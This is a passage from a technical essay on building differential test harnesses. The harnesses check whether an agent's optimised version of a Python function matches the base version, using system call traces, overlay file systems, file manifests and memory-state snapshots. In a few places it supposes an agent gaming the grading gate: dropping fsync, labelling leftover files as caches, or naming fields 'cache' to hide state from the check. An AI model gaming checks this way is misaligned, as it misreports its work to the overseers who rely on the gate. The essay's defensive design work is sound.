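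Hosek and Cadar point out that ptrace can't intercept some requests for the time, because Linux answers them without entering the kernel. It also can't intercept operations on locks that a program implements entirely in its own memory. Two traces can therefore differ without the cause appearing in either one.

### Why raw traces mislead

Suppose `export_report` receives 1,000 rows, numbered 1 to 1000, each with an amount of 10.00, and yesterday's report is already in place. With the arguments shortened, and without the calls Python makes to inspect each newly opened file, the base version's trace is:

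```
openat("/out/report.csv.tmp", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC) = 3
write(3, "1,10.00\n", 8) = 8
write(3, "2,10.00\n", 8) = 8
...                                   (998 more writes)
close(3) = 0
rename("/out/report.csv.tmp", "/out/report.csv") = 0
```

The candidate's trace is much shorter:

```
openat("/out/report.csv", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC) = 3
write(3, "1,10.00\n2,10.00\n"..., 9893) = 9893
close(3) = 0
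openat("/out/report.csv.idx", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT|O_TRUNC) = 3
write(3, "1\n2\n3\n"..., 3892) = 3892
close(3) = 0
```

Requiring identical traces would reject this candidate, but it would also reject the revised version that merges the writes and keeps everything else. Every system call takes time, so making fewer of them is often the purpose of an optimisation.

Measuring how much the traces differ doesn't solve the problem. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into another. If the harness compares only call names, the base version's trace has 1,003 entries, the revised version's has 4 and the candidate's has 6. The revised version and the candidate are both 999 edits from the base version. The merged writes account for so many edits that the missing rename and the extra file don't affect the score.

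### From calls to effects

It is more useful to compare what the calls did. The harness first selects the calls that matter. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek et al., 2025) takes this approach to work out what shell commands do. The tool runs each command with many combinations of options and files, and uses `strace` with a seccomp-BPF filter to record only a narrow set of calls related to files and the current directory. It classes each recorded call as a read or a write. For example, opening a file for reading is a read, while creating or deleting one is a write. In simplified form, its trace of `rm` on an ordinary file is "read path, delete path".

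For `export_report`, the harness would keep successful calls that create, write, shorten, rename or delete files, force data to disk, start processes or send data. It can drop memory allocation and failed attempts to open a file. It also has to exclude Python's startup, which opens many files while importing modules. It can mark where the function starts and ends by making a recognisable, harmless call just before and after it runs, such as checking whether a file named `/harness-begin` exists.

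Next, the harness gives descriptors, processes and temporary files stable names. In the candidate's trace, descriptor 3 refers first to the report and then to the index, so the harness replaces each descriptor with the name of the file it refers to at that point in the trace. Process numbers become labels such as "parent" and "child 1". Temporary file names become numbered placeholders such as `TEMP1`, so the harness can still check whether the program renamed the file it had just written.

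The harness then groups the calls by resource, with one list for each file, network connection or child process. A file stays in the same list after it is renamed, for example from `report.csv.tmp` to `report.csv`, because it is still the same file.

The harness reduces the calls in each list to their effects. It treats calls that do the same job, such as `rename` and `renameat`, as one kind of effect. It merges successive writes into the data they produced, so the 1,000 writes become one block of 9,893 bytes. The harness should use the byte count that each call returns, because a call can write less than the program requested.

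Merging writes is safe for the report but not for every resource. The network protocol UDP delivers each message separately, so if a program sends 1,000 messages over it, merging them changes what the receiver gets. When several processes append to one log, splitting a line across two writes lets another process's text appear in the middle. The table of binding behaviours should therefore list where the number of writes matters.

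These steps reduce the three traces to a few effects each:

| Base version | Revised version | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| create `TEMP1` | create `TEMP1` | empty yesterday's `report.csv` |
| write 9,893 bytes to `TEMP1` | write 9,893 bytes to `TEMP1` | write 9,893 bytes to `report.csv` |
| rename `TEMP1` to `report.csv` | rename `TEMP1` to `report.csv` | create `report.csv.idx` |
| | | write 3,892 bytes to `report.csv.idx` |

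The revised version now matches the base version, and the candidate doesn't.

Classing calls only as reads or writes would lose part of this result. If the harness counted a rename as a write and ignored temporary files, it would record both the base version and the candidate as writing `report.csv` and miss change (c). Lamprou and colleagues report that Caruca produced correct specifications for 59 of 60 commands, but those specifications cover broader properties, such as which files a command deletes and whether several copies can safely share its work. Their result is good evidence that a narrow selection of calls can be enough, but it doesn't show that two classes are enough to compare versions.

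### Which orderings to compare

Other orders of system calls may be just as good as the base version's. Kejstová and colleagues define two calls as commuting if each has the same outcome in either order. For example, two reads with no write between them commute. Their method starts from a recorded trace and repeatedly swaps neighbouring calls that commute. It requires one call to come before another only if that order holds in every sequence these swaps can produce. A candidate that read two configuration files in the opposite order would therefore pass.

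This definition is too lenient for change (c). A program can rename its temporary file while the file is still open, and then write the data. The write and the rename succeed in either order and leave the same final file, so they commute. But if the rename comes first, another program may open the report and find it empty.

The table therefore has to list the orderings that matter to an outside observer, and all others can vary. `export_report` may put new data at the report's path only by renaming a file to that path, and it may not write to that file afterwards. A payment program might have to save the payment before it sends the receipt.

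### When the process dies midway

Change (c) makes no difference to the finished report, but it matters if something kills the process partway through.

The base version doesn't change yesterday's report until the last of its 1,003 calls. If the process dies before then, the old report is still complete, although a temporary file may remain. The candidate empties the old report with its first call, so if the process dies before the next one, the file contains neither yesterday's figures nor today's. A full disk can cause the same loss, because the old report is already empty when the write fails and Python raises an error.

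A harness can test this directly, because `strace` can send a kill signal when a program reaches a chosen call. On each run, the harness restores the starting state, kills the program at a different call, and checks that `report.csv` contains either the whole old report or the whole new one. The candidate fails when it is killed at its first write. Testing a small sample of the base version's 1,000 writes should be enough.

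Power failures are harder to test. Sankaran and colleagues note that a write call can return before the data is in storage, and that a separate call, `fsync`, guarantees the data is stored. Neither version of `export_report` calls `fsync`, so although the base version protects the old report if the process dies, it doesn't guarantee a complete report after a power cut.

Suppose the base version did call `fsync` before the rename. Waiting for storage is slow, so an agent could easily speed up the program by removing the call. The files would still match after every normal run, and also after the kill tests, because the kernel keeps the data in memory when a process dies. The trace would show that the call was missing.

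### Comparing traces as graphs

Sankaran and colleagues turn long traces into graphs that a person can inspect. They label each call with its name and the top two directory levels of the file's path. Each label becomes a node, and an arrow connects two nodes if one call directly follows the other, with a number showing how often this happens. To compare two programs, they combine the graphs and colour the nodes and arrows that occur in only one program.

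They demonstrate the method on `ls`, which lists files, and `ls -l`, which also shows their details. The nodes that occur only for `ls -l` include reads of `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group`, which contain user and group names, and no node occurs only for `ls`.

If the labels included full paths, a graph of `export_report` would show the rename only for the base version. The base version's 1,000 writes would form one node, with an arrow back to itself marked 999. The revised version would have the same node without that arrow, so comparing only the nodes would not flag the merged writes as a difference.

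The graph can lose an ordering that matters, though, because it records only which calls are next to each other. Suppose a program writes a log message before and after each step, and the harness records only writes and renames:

```
log, write data, log, rename, log
log, rename, log, write data, log
```

The second program renames its file too early, but if the labels include only directories, both traces have the same nodes and the same four arrows, each used once. The graph is useful for showing where two traces differ, but a pass-or-fail check also needs the explicit ordering rules.

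### Running versions in step

Multi-version execution systems run several versions of a program at the same time and compare their system calls as they happen. *Safe Software Updates via Multi-version Execution* describes Mx, an earlier system by Hosek and Cadar that runs an old and a new version together so the program can survive a crash in either one. When one version makes a system call, Mx holds it until the other version makes one too. If the calls and their arguments match, Mx normally carries out the call once and gives both versions the result. Both versions therefore receive the same random numbers, clock readings and network data, which is hard to arrange when they run separately.

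To see how often updates change a program's system calls, the researchers traced 164 successive revisions of the web server Lighttpd while running its regression tests. They ignored arguments and return values, and collapsed repeated polling. In 156 revisions, the trace matched the previous revision's. One of those 156 introduced a critical crash bug that the traces didn't show. Most of the 164 revisions were presumably ordinary maintenance, and edits meant to make a program faster would probably change the calls more often.

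Running versions in step tolerates few harmless differences. Mx couldn't handle a Lighttpd revision that read additional random data, because the extra read changed the sequence of calls. Varan allows more differences by making one version the leader, which carries out the calls and records the results in shared memory. The other versions, called followers, read those results instead of repeating the calls. If a follower makes a different call, a small filter either allows it or stops the follower. With suitable filters, Varan could run that Lighttpd revision alongside its predecessor, as well as another revision that made two additional checks of the user's identity.

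Hosek and Cadar also describe a version that buffers more data and so makes one write where another version makes two, like the merged writes in `export_report`. Varan's design covers such cases, but the prototype's filters could only let a follower add or leave out calls.

*A DSL Approach to Reconcile Equivalent Divergent Program Executions* (Pina, Grumberg and colleagues, 2017) added a small language for writing these exceptions. A rule can match calls between the two versions, accept calls in a different order, skip one of the leader's calls, or let the follower carry out a call of its own. Seven rules were enough to run versions of the data store Redis that were up to 730 commits apart.

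Some programs don't make the same sequence of system calls on every run. *Dynamic Software Updates for Unmodified Browsers through Multi-Version Execution* (2021) reports that existing tools stop immediately when applied to modern browsers. Browsers compile some code while it runs, and counters that change without any system call can affect how they optimise it. The resulting code may make different calls to do the same thing. Reducing each trace to its effects is more promising for such programs than adding an exception for every variation.

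A grading gate shouldn't copy its exceptions from these systems without checking them, because the systems tolerate differences to keep several versions running. For example, when a Redis version writes more bytes after a protocol change, one of Pina and colleagues' rules adjusts the result of the call so that the version can continue. In a test harness, a rule like that could hide a change in the program's output.

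They also derive some rules automatically by comparing `strace` logs from two versions. A gate that did this with the base version and the candidate could turn the candidate's mistakes into permitted differences. *Mvedsua* (Pina, Andronidis and colleagues, 2019) is closer to what a gate needs. The programmer specifies the expected differences between the old and new versions, and the system rolls back the update if it detects any others.

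## Comparing files, environment and leftover processes

Some changes, such as the extra index file in change (d), are easier to find by checking what the program left behind after it ended than by reading a trace of the steps it took.

### Listing files before and after a run

The simplest way to find changed files is to make a manifest, a list of every path with some details about it, before the run and again afterwards. This Python function makes one:

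```python
def manifest(root):
    entries = {}
    for folder, dirs, files in os.walk(root):
        for name in dirs + files:
            path = os.path.join(folder, name)
            info, data = os.lstat(path), None
            if stat.S_ISLNK(info.st_mode):
                data = os.readlink(path)
            elif stat.S_ISREG(info.st_mode):
                with open(path, "rb") as f:
                    data = hashlib.sha256(f.read()).hexdigest()
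            entries[path] = (info.st_mode, info.st_uid, info.st_gid, data)
    return entries
```

Each entry holds the file's type, permissions, owner and group, and a hash of its contents. For a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another path, the entry holds that path instead of a hash.

The harness makes a manifest before and after each version's run. If the two "before" manifests differ, the harness failed to restore the starting state. The verdict comes from comparing the two "after" manifests.

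The harness needs the second manifest even if the program fails. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), which measures how coding agents work, describes a test that hashed files before and after seven commands. One command exited with status 7 but still changed a source file. Another created a test file outside the set of files declared as source code. A manifest of `/out` would likewise miss a file that the candidate left in the user's home directory. Hashing the whole disk before and after every run would find that file, but it would be slow.

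### Recording changes with an overlay

An overlay file system avoids the scan. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes the Linux version, which merges a lower and an upper directory into the single directory that the program sees. The lower directory holds the starting state, and a harness leaves the upper one empty at first. New files go into the upper directory. When the program opens an existing file for writing, Linux copies it from the lower directory to the upper one, and the program changes the copy.

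Deleting a file can't alter the lower directory, so Linux puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper directory under the deleted file's name. If the program deletes a directory and creates a new one with the same name, Linux marks the new directory as opaque, which hides everything in the old one. A harness that ignored this mark would list the deleted files as still present.

After the run, the upper directory contains little besides the changes, and replacing it with an empty one restores the starting state. It can also contain unchanged files, because Linux copies a file there when the program opens it for writing, even if the program then writes nothing. The harness should therefore compare each file in the upper directory with the original, as Caruca (Lamprou et al.) does.

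*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, by Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, presents `try`, a command that runs another program inside overlays and lists the changes that program makes. It creates one overlay for each top-level directory, so it also records files written to unexpected places. This is useful because people who used `try` often rejected a command's changes when it had written outside the expected directory. In 25 benchmarks, checksums of the whole file tree matched those from running the same programs without `try`.

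Some less common operations behave differently in an overlay. By default, renaming a directory from the lower layer fails with the error for moving files between disks. A candidate that renamed such a directory instead of copying it would fail in the harness but work in production, unless the harness turned on the `redirect_dir` option. Programs inside `try` also run as a kind of administrator and can write to files whose permissions forbid it. Neither version would get a `PermissionError`, so the harness would miss a change in how the candidate handles one.

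Another approach is to store the base version's file changes once. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of the files that each C program created, modified or deleted, and checks the Rust translation against it. It tracks the changes with Falco, a security monitoring tool.

### One run of each version

This example uses the same 1,000 rows as the system call traces, with yesterday's report at `/out/report.csv`. The harness gives each version its own empty upper directory.

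The base version creates its temporary file in the upper directory and renames it to `report.csv`, which hides yesterday's report. The temporary name needs no whiteout because the lower directory never contained it. The candidate opens `report.csv` directly, so Linux creates a copy in the upper directory for it to overwrite. It then creates the index. The change lists are:

| Path | Base version | Candidate version |
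|---|---|---|
| `/out/report.csv` | modified, 9,893 bytes | modified, 9,893 bytes, same hash |
| `/out/report.csv.idx` | no file | created, 3,892 bytes |

The maintainers' table has a one-way rule for files left in the directory, so the candidate fails because of the index. The missing rename doesn't appear in either list.

The one-directional rule should apply to the files that exist after the run, not to the change lists. Suppose an earlier crash left a `report.csv.tmp` in the starting state. The base version overwrites and renames that file, so its change list contains a whiteout for the old name. A candidate that uses a different temporary name would leave the old file in place. Its change list would be a subset of the base version's, so a comparison of the lists would pass it, even though the nightly job would now collect a broken report that the base version would have removed.

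### Which file details to compare

Besides its contents, a file has many details that a harness could compare. These defaults suit most programs:

| Detail | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and type | exact match, or one-directional for extra files | other programs look for files by name |
| Contents | exact match | other programs read them |
| Permissions, owner and group | exact match | they decide who can read or change the file |
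| Symbolic links | compare the path each link points to | replacing a link with a copy stops later updates |
| Hard links | compare which names share one file | writing through one name changes the others |
| Modification time | match after normalisation | the value always differs, but tools may check whether it changed |
| Access time and inode number (the file system's own identifier) | ignore | few programs use them, and overlays can alter them |
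| Order of names in a directory | ignore by sorting the paths | most file systems don't promise an order |

The two versions of `export_report` can leave the report with different permissions. The base version creates a new file with default permissions, while the candidate reuses the old file and keeps its permissions. If an administrator had restricted yesterday's report to one group, the base version might make today's report readable by everyone, while the candidate would keep it restricted. The candidate's behaviour is arguably better, but the maintainers should decide that in advance. The difference appears only if the starting report has non-default permissions, so at least one test needs such a file.

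Hard links are two or more names for the same file. Suppose a backup script gives yesterday's report a second name, `backup.csv`. The base version's rename replaces one name and leaves the backup intact. The candidate overwrites the shared file, which destroys the backup. An overlay can hide this damage. As Brown notes, copying a file to the upper directory breaks its hard links unless the `index` option is on. The candidate then overwrites only its own copy, and the backup survives during the test.

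Modification times matter to build tools such as `make`, which rebuild anything that depends on a recently changed file. A code generator might avoid needless rebuilds by not rewriting a file when its contents would stay the same. If a candidate always rewrote the file, the hashes would match but every build would take longer. The harness can catch this by giving all starting files an old modification time and checking which ones each version updated. For a program that unpacks archives, the harness should also check that each new file has the time stored in the archive.

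Listing order can affect the program under test as well as the comparison. In a merged directory, an overlay lists files from the upper directory before those from the lower one. A program that processes files in the order it finds them may therefore produce different results in the harness and in production.

### Files whose bytes vary

A ZIP archive stores a modification time for each file inside it, so two runs a few seconds apart can produce different bytes from the same data. Comparing such files requires some knowledge of their format.

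The most general tool for this is diffoscope, which unpacks archives, including nested ones, and converts many binary formats to readable text before comparing them. Supported formats include ZIP and tar archives, SQLite databases, compiled Java and Python files, and Linux programs. If it doesn't recognise a format, it compares the raw bytes in hexadecimal. It can also match files that have similar contents but different names. According to Reproducible Builds' *diffoscope*, the tool began in a Debian project, as part of a wider effort to ensure that anyone who builds the same source code gets exactly the same bytes.

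That purpose makes it better at explaining differences than at deciding which ones matter. A stored timestamp is a fault to someone trying to make builds identical, but a grading gate needs its own rule for which differences count. The gate can compare the hashes first and stop if they match. If they differ, it can unpack both archives and compare the names, contents and permissions, ignoring the times. Where possible, it is better to keep the timestamps from differing at all. Many build tools use the environment variable `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` in place of the current time, and if both runs set it to the same value, an exact match may work again.

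Masks for binary files can hide as many differences as masks for text. *Themis* (2026), which tests file systems, lists the byte ranges that differ between two disk states and counts the differences before and after masking what it calls nuisance fields. A harness that saved both counts would let an auditor see how much its masks had removed.

Two archives with the same contents are not always interchangeable. A candidate could save time by storing files without compressing them, which might make the archive ten times larger, so the harness should at least report the size. If a recipient checks a digital signature or a published checksum, the archives must match byte for byte.

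Compiled files cause false alarms in almost every test of Python code. Python saves compiled copies of imported modules in `__pycache__` directories, and these copies differ because the two versions have different source code. Running both versions with `python -B` stops Python from writing them. If the program under test is a compiler, its compiled output is the product, so the harness should run that output on further inputs and compare the results.

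### Database rows

Two database files can also hold the same rows but differ byte for byte, because the layout may depend on the order of insertions and on space left by deleted rows. So a harness should compare the rows.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this to score AI agents on tasks in replicas of four business services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The benchmark saves every table before and after a task, matches the rows by primary key (the column that identifies each row), and lists those that the agent added, deleted or modified. The agent fails if it makes any change that the task doesn't require, except to fields that the benchmark explicitly ignores, such as `updated_at`. In a differential test, the changes made by the base version would replace the task's requirements.

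The last rule catches side effects. Pysklo and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark for checking only the state that the task asked for and not changes to unrelated data. Similarly, a harness that compared only `report.csv` would miss the index file. Duplicates also need checking. The evaluator in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) rejects an agent that creates a duplicate support ticket, even though the required ticket exists.

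Matching rows by primary key is unreliable when the database generates the keys. If the base version inserts order A and then order B, they get keys 1 and 2. A candidate that inserts them in the opposite order swaps the keys, and the harness reports two modified rows. The harness can avoid this by matching rows on a stable column, such as the customer's order reference, and replacing the generated keys with placeholders in every table that contains them. This is safe only if nothing outside the database uses the keys.

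If the harness ignored `updated_at` completely, it would miss a candidate that stopped updating the column. A program that uses the column to find recently changed rows and copy them to another system would then skip those rows. The harness can ignore the column's exact values and still check that both versions updated it in the same rows.

### Working directory and environment variables

Every process has a working directory, which determines what relative paths mean, and a set of environment variables, which hold settings such as the language and time zone. When a process starts another, the child normally receives copies of both, and changing them doesn't affect the parent. A separate program could therefore change only its own directory, which is why `cd` has to be built into the shell.

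A harness that starts a program and waits for it to end therefore can't find these changes by looking at its own environment. It also can't rely on `/proc/PID/environ`, where Linux shows a process's variables, because that file normally shows the values from when the process started. To test a Python function, the harness has to record `os.getcwd()` and `os.environ` inside the process, before and after the call. `os.environ` doesn't include changes made directly by C code, but a small child process started after the call inherits those changes and can print them.

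A speed-up can cause such changes as a side effect. The Unix `sort` command often runs faster with `LC_ALL=C`, because it then compares bytes. A candidate that set this variable for its whole process would get the faster sort, but every program it started later would inherit the setting and might sort names differently or print messages in English. Setting the variable only for the `sort` command avoids the problem.

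A changed working directory can put files in the wrong place. Suppose a candidate calls `os.chdir("out")` and doesn't change back. If the caller then writes to `out/summary.csv`, the path now refers to `out/out/summary.csv`. A test that calls the function once and uses absolute paths won't show this.

Environment variables and the working directory are also inputs. The tests that Okhravi and colleagues describe can set both, and some of the C programs read their configuration from the environment. If an edit breaks how a program handles a variable, only a test that sets that variable can reveal it.

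### Processes, ports and locks

A candidate can return sooner by leaving work to a background process. If `export_report` started a child process to write the file and returned the row count without waiting for it to finish, it would return much sooner, but a caller that opened the report immediately might find the old version or part of the new one.

To catch this, the harness should record the files and any leftover processes as soon as the program ends or the function returns. If it waited a few seconds, the background process might finish and the harness would miss the difference. It should then stop any leftover processes before the next run, because one from the base version's run could change files and the harness could attribute those changes to the wrong run. *ShellVis* (2026), a tool that shows what each command in a shell script does to files, may similarly attribute a change to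 the wrong command if several commands write at the same time.

Leftover processes can be hard to find because a background process can detach itself from the program that started it. On Linux, the harness can put each run in its own control group, which tracks every process started inside it. A PID namespace, which gives a run its own set of process numbers, also contains these processes, but Linux kills everything in the namespace when its first process ends. If that first process is the program under test, Linux kills any leftover processes before the harness can list them, so the harness should first start a small supervisor that launches the program.

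A surviving process may also keep a network port open. The harness should compare the address as well as the port number, since a service that listened only to the local machine may now accept connections from the whole network. If the operating system assigns the port number, it can vary, so the harness can replace it with a placeholder.

Programs take turns using locks, which can be files or records held by the operating system. A leftover lock file appears in the manifest, but a lock held by the operating system doesn't, so the harness should use a separate process to try to acquire it without waiting. If the attempt succeeds after the base version runs but fails after the candidate runs, the candidate hasn't released the lock.

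### What the final state does not show

Neither a manifest nor an overlay records a file that a program creates and deletes during the run. That is harmless for the base version's temporary report, but it would be serious if a candidate briefly wrote customers' passwords to a shared directory.

The final state also doesn't show the order of writes, so testing change (c) still requires a system call trace or a test that kills the process partway through. It doesn't show whether data would survive a power cut either. Brown describes a "volatile" option for overlays that skips all requests to force data to the upper layer's storage. This speeds up tests by removing most of the time those requests take, so timings from such an overlay are a poor guide to the speed of a program that depends on the requests.

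Comparing local state also misses effects on other machines. *ShellVis* isolates changes to files but not network requests. A candidate that sends each customer two emails instead of one may leave the local disk in the same state. The usual remedy is to replace the remote service with a local copy whose state the harness can read. Pysklo and colleagues' replicas only have to match the real services' responses to the requests that their tasks use. They don't need to reproduce notifications, but a harness for a calendar program might need replicas that do. A candidate that moved a meeting twice could leave the same final row as the base version and still send everyone an extra message.

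### When a leftover cache file is acceptable

The candidate never reads the index that change (d) writes, so writing it takes time without making anything faster. A request for speed therefore doesn't justify the change, even though it looks like an optimisation because programs often save an index to avoid repeating work. The index could also mislead people later. If the maintainers went back to the base version, each new report would sit beside an index from an older one.

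I would allow a real cache, which stores results for later runs to reuse, if it meets four conditions. It must be in a directory meant for caches, where the nightly job won't collect it. Deleting it must not change the program's results. Its size must be limited, and its permissions must be at least as strict as those of the data it came from. The table should name the permitted directory before any candidate runs, because a rule that only says "caches are allowed" would let an agent describe any leftover file as a cache.

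Restoring the starting state before every run makes caches look safer than they are, because the candidate never gets to read an old one. The harness needs a sequence of runs in which it restores everything except the cache:

| Run | Cache at the start | Fault that the run can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| first input | none | wrong result while creating the cache |
| same input again | from the first run | wrong result when reading the cache |
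| changed input | from the previous run | old data in the new result |
| same changed input again | cut off halfway | crash or wrong result after an interrupted write |

The base version runs on the same inputs, and all the other channels must match each time. For the changed input, the harness should alter one amount but keep the row identifiers, file size and modification time the same, because a cache that checks only those details will return the old figure.

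## Comparing changes to arguments and global state

Two runs can leave identical files on disk but different objects in memory. The difference in memory matters when the caller keeps running, because it may still use the list it passed in, its process settings, and anything else the function can reach. Change (e), which reorders the caller's list, is an example.

### Two ways to cut an element from a list

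The two list functions from CrossHair's documentation, mentioned earlier, differ only in what they leave in their argument. Each should delete the element at position `i`:

```python
def cut1(a, i):
    a[i:i+1] = []

def cut2(a, i):
    a[:] = a[:i] + a[i+1:]
```

For most positions, the functions leave the same list behind. On `[9, 0]` with `i` = 0, both leave `[0]`.

Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so −1 means the last element. In `cut1`, `i+1` is 0, and the slice `a[-1:0]` is empty because it starts at the last element and stops before the first. Replacing it with nothing leaves `[9, 0]`. In `cut2`, `a[:-1]` is `[9]` and `a[0:]` is the whole list, so joining them gives `[9, 9, 0]`.

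Both results are wrong, since a correct deletion would leave `[9]`. The functions agree again at −2, and they agree at −1 if the list has fewer than two elements. To find the difference, a harness has to test −1 on a list of two or more elements.

### Recording what changed in memory

The harness runs each version in its own process, so it can't compare their objects directly. It can compare text descriptions of them:

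1. Start a process for one version, import its modules and build the arguments.
2. Describe the arguments and a chosen set of global variables as text.
3. Call the function and keep its result or error.
4. Describe the arguments, the result and the same globals in one pass.
5. Do the same for the other version and compare the texts from step 4.

If the texts from step 2 differ, the two runs didn't start from the same state. A short function can write the descriptions:

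```python
def describe(x, seen):
    if x is None or isinstance(x, (bool, int, float, str)):
        return [type(x).__name__, repr(x)]
    if isinstance(x, tuple):
        return ["tuple", [describe(v, seen) for v in x]]
    if id(x) in seen:                     # met this object before
        return ["same as", seen[id(x)]]
    seen[id(x)] = len(seen)               # number each new object
    if isinstance(x, list):
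        return ["list", [describe(v, seen) for v in x]]
    if isinstance(x, dict):
        return ["dict", [[describe(k, seen), describe(v, seen)]
                         for k, v in x.items()]]
    return [type(x).__qualname__, describe(vars(x), seen)]
```

A real harness would need more cases, such as sets. It should treat a type it can't describe as inconclusive, not as a match.

Python's own test runner provides a starting list of globals to compare. Debian's *save_env.py* names 28 things that a test should leave unchanged, including the import path, locale, log handlers, warning filters and registry of archive formats. For the import path, the test runner saves both the list's identity and a shallow copy of its contents, so it can detect a test that adds an entry or replaces the list with a new one. Replacing the list matters to any code that stored a reference to the old one. Identities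 differ between processes, so a differential harness should record only whether each name still refers to the same object as before the run.

A shallow copy wouldn't reveal that a candidate had silenced an existing log handler's warnings by raising its level. The 28 items also leave out signal handlers and the state of the random-number generator. If the base version draws 1,000 random numbers and the candidate draws one, a seeded simulation that runs next will get different numbers. A faster algorithm may well draw fewer, so the harness should report this difference without failing the candidate, unless callers need repeatable runs. It should fail a candidate that calls `random.seed(0)`, because every later draw in the process becomes predictable. The harness can detect this by running the candidate from two different seeds. If the generator ends in the same state both times, the candidate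 has probably reset it.

Testing class variables requires more than one object. An agent might move `self.items = []` out of a `Basket` class's constructor and into the class body, to avoid creating a list for each basket. A test with one basket would pass, but with two baskets, an item appended to one basket's list would appear in both.

### Where copies and equality tests fail

CrossHair runs both functions in one process and detects changed arguments by comparing them with copies. The arguments must therefore support deep copying and equality tests, and both can fail. According to Python's *copy* documentation, deep copying doesn't work on files or sockets, and it returns functions and classes unchanged. A class can also define its own copying method. If that method returned the original object, any change to the object would also appear in the "copy", and the comparison would miss it.

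The harness can record an open file's path and current position. If the base version reads only a header line and the candidate reads the whole file, the caller's next read returns nothing after the candidate runs. The harness can also compare the items left in an iterator after each run. This matches CrossHair, which treats iterators as equal if they produce the same values.

For most other objects, CrossHair uses the equality method that their class defines. If two `Order` objects count as equal whenever their order numbers match, a candidate that set an order's total to zero would pass. Comparing the objects' fields instead avoids this problem. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) describes a tool that records the object a method ran on, all the method's arguments and its result. The tool reads public and private fields directly,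 which reduces the risk that observing an object will change it.

NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result, doesn't equal itself, so an equality test can report a difference between two identical results. CrossHair makes an exception for NaN. The `describe` function compares printed forms, so two NaNs match, but 1, 1.0 and `True` don't, even though they are equal in Python.

Equality also ignores whether two references lead to the same object:

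```python
[{} for _ in range(3)]       # three separate dictionaries
[{}] * 3                     # one dictionary, listed three times
```

These lists are equal in Python, and JSON would store the same text for both. But if the caller writes an amount into the first dictionary of each list, the amount appears once in the first list and three times in the second. `describe` numbers each list, dictionary or other object the first time it reaches that object, so its description of the second list contains two "same as" entries. The numbering also stops the function from running forever when an object refers back to itself. Step 4 describes the arguments and the result in one pass, so the description also shows when a candidate returns the caller's own list instead of a new one.

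Comparing every field is too strict when an edit replaces a data structure. For example, a job queue might change from a sorted list to a heap, a partly ordered structure that makes adding jobs faster. The private fields then differ even if the jobs come out in the same order. For such a class, the harness needs a custom description of the object's state, perhaps the order in which jobs leave a copy of the queue.

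### What PolDet found

A test pollutes shared state if it leaves behind a change that could make another test fail. *Reliable Testing* (Gyori, Shi and colleagues, 2015) presents PolDet, a tool that finds such tests in Java. Before and after each test, PolDet records everything reachable from static fields, Java's counterpart to global variables. It treats the objects as a graph, with fields as labelled links. Two states match if their objects pair off one to one with the same links and the same simple values, so memory addresses don't matter.

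PolDet reported 324 of the 6,105 tests in 26 projects. Gyori and colleagues, who were not developers on the projects, judged 194 of these reports (60%) to be real. They counted a report as real if someone could write a reasonable test whose result depended on whether it ran before or after the reported test. Without exclusions for known noise, such as counters inside a mocking library, PolDet reported 575 tests. Fields that a program fills in only when it first needs them often caused false alarms. With PolDet, the test suites took 4.5 times as long to run (geometric mean), and the suite for one project that embeds a Ruby interpreter took more than 1,000 times as long.

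In Apache Hadoop, one test changed a shared directory setting and didn't restore it. No other test read the setting at the time, so nothing failed. Developers later added a test that relied on the original value, and it began to fail intermittently once Java 7 changed the order in which tests ran.

A differential harness compares the final states of two versions, so it doesn't report a state change that both versions make. That should remove many of PolDet's false alarms, but not those caused by a cache that only the candidate has. PolDet's reports came from 46 static fields, and for 43 of them, the reports were either all real or all false. Maintainers may therefore be able to settle most differences with one decision per global variable.

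PolDet ignores the static fields of classes that Java loads during a test, because they have no earlier state to compare. Loading all classes in advance found nine more real polluters but produced 144 more reports. Python modules that a function imports during the call also have no earlier state to compare.

Generated tests can pollute state too. *CoverUp* (2024) describes a test, written by a language model, that overwrote global constants and then tried to clean up by deleting them. The test passed alone but made later tests fail. CoverUp runs each test in isolation by default to avoid this.

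### Caches

Adding a cache is one of the easiest ways to speed up a function. In Python it can take one line, `@functools.cache`, which stores each result and returns it when a caller passes the same arguments again. That line also creates global state that can change, as Zadka (2019) points out about the similar `lru_cache` in *A Local LRU Cache*.

A snapshot shows different changes depending on how the agent wrote the cache. If the cache is a dictionary in the module, the snapshot shows a new entry after the first call, even if the cache works perfectly. `functools.cache` keeps its entries inside the wrapped function, so a snapshot of the module's data misses them. `cached_property` stores its result as a new attribute on the object, so reading such a property on an argument can change the argument's description. In all three cases, the snapshot doesn't show whether the cache returns the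 right results.

In *Finding Polluter Tests Using Java PathFinder*, Yi, Wei and colleagues avoided false alarms from caches in a new version of PolDet by skipping every field whose name or class name contains "cache". They found 26 polluting tests among 1,242. They accepted that the rule could miss some polluting tests. A grading gate shouldn't use this rule, because an agent could hide any state from the check by putting "cache" in a field or class name.

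As with cache files, the faults usually appear only on a later call. In this example, the candidate adds the line marked with a comment:

```python
rates = {"EUR": 1.10}

def set_rate(currency, value):
    rates[currency] = value

@functools.cache                          # added by the candidate
def to_dollars(amount, currency):
    return round(amount * rates[currency], 2)
```

Three calls expose the stale entry:

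| Call | Base version | Candidate | Candidate that clears its cache in `set_rate` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `to_dollars(100, "EUR")` | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| `set_rate("EUR", 1.20)` | `None` | `None` | `None` |
| `to_dollars(100, "EUR")` | 120.0 | 110.0 | 120.0 |

If the harness started a new process for each call, all three versions would match, whatever rate it set beforehand. Snapshots of `rates` also match, because every version stores 1.20.

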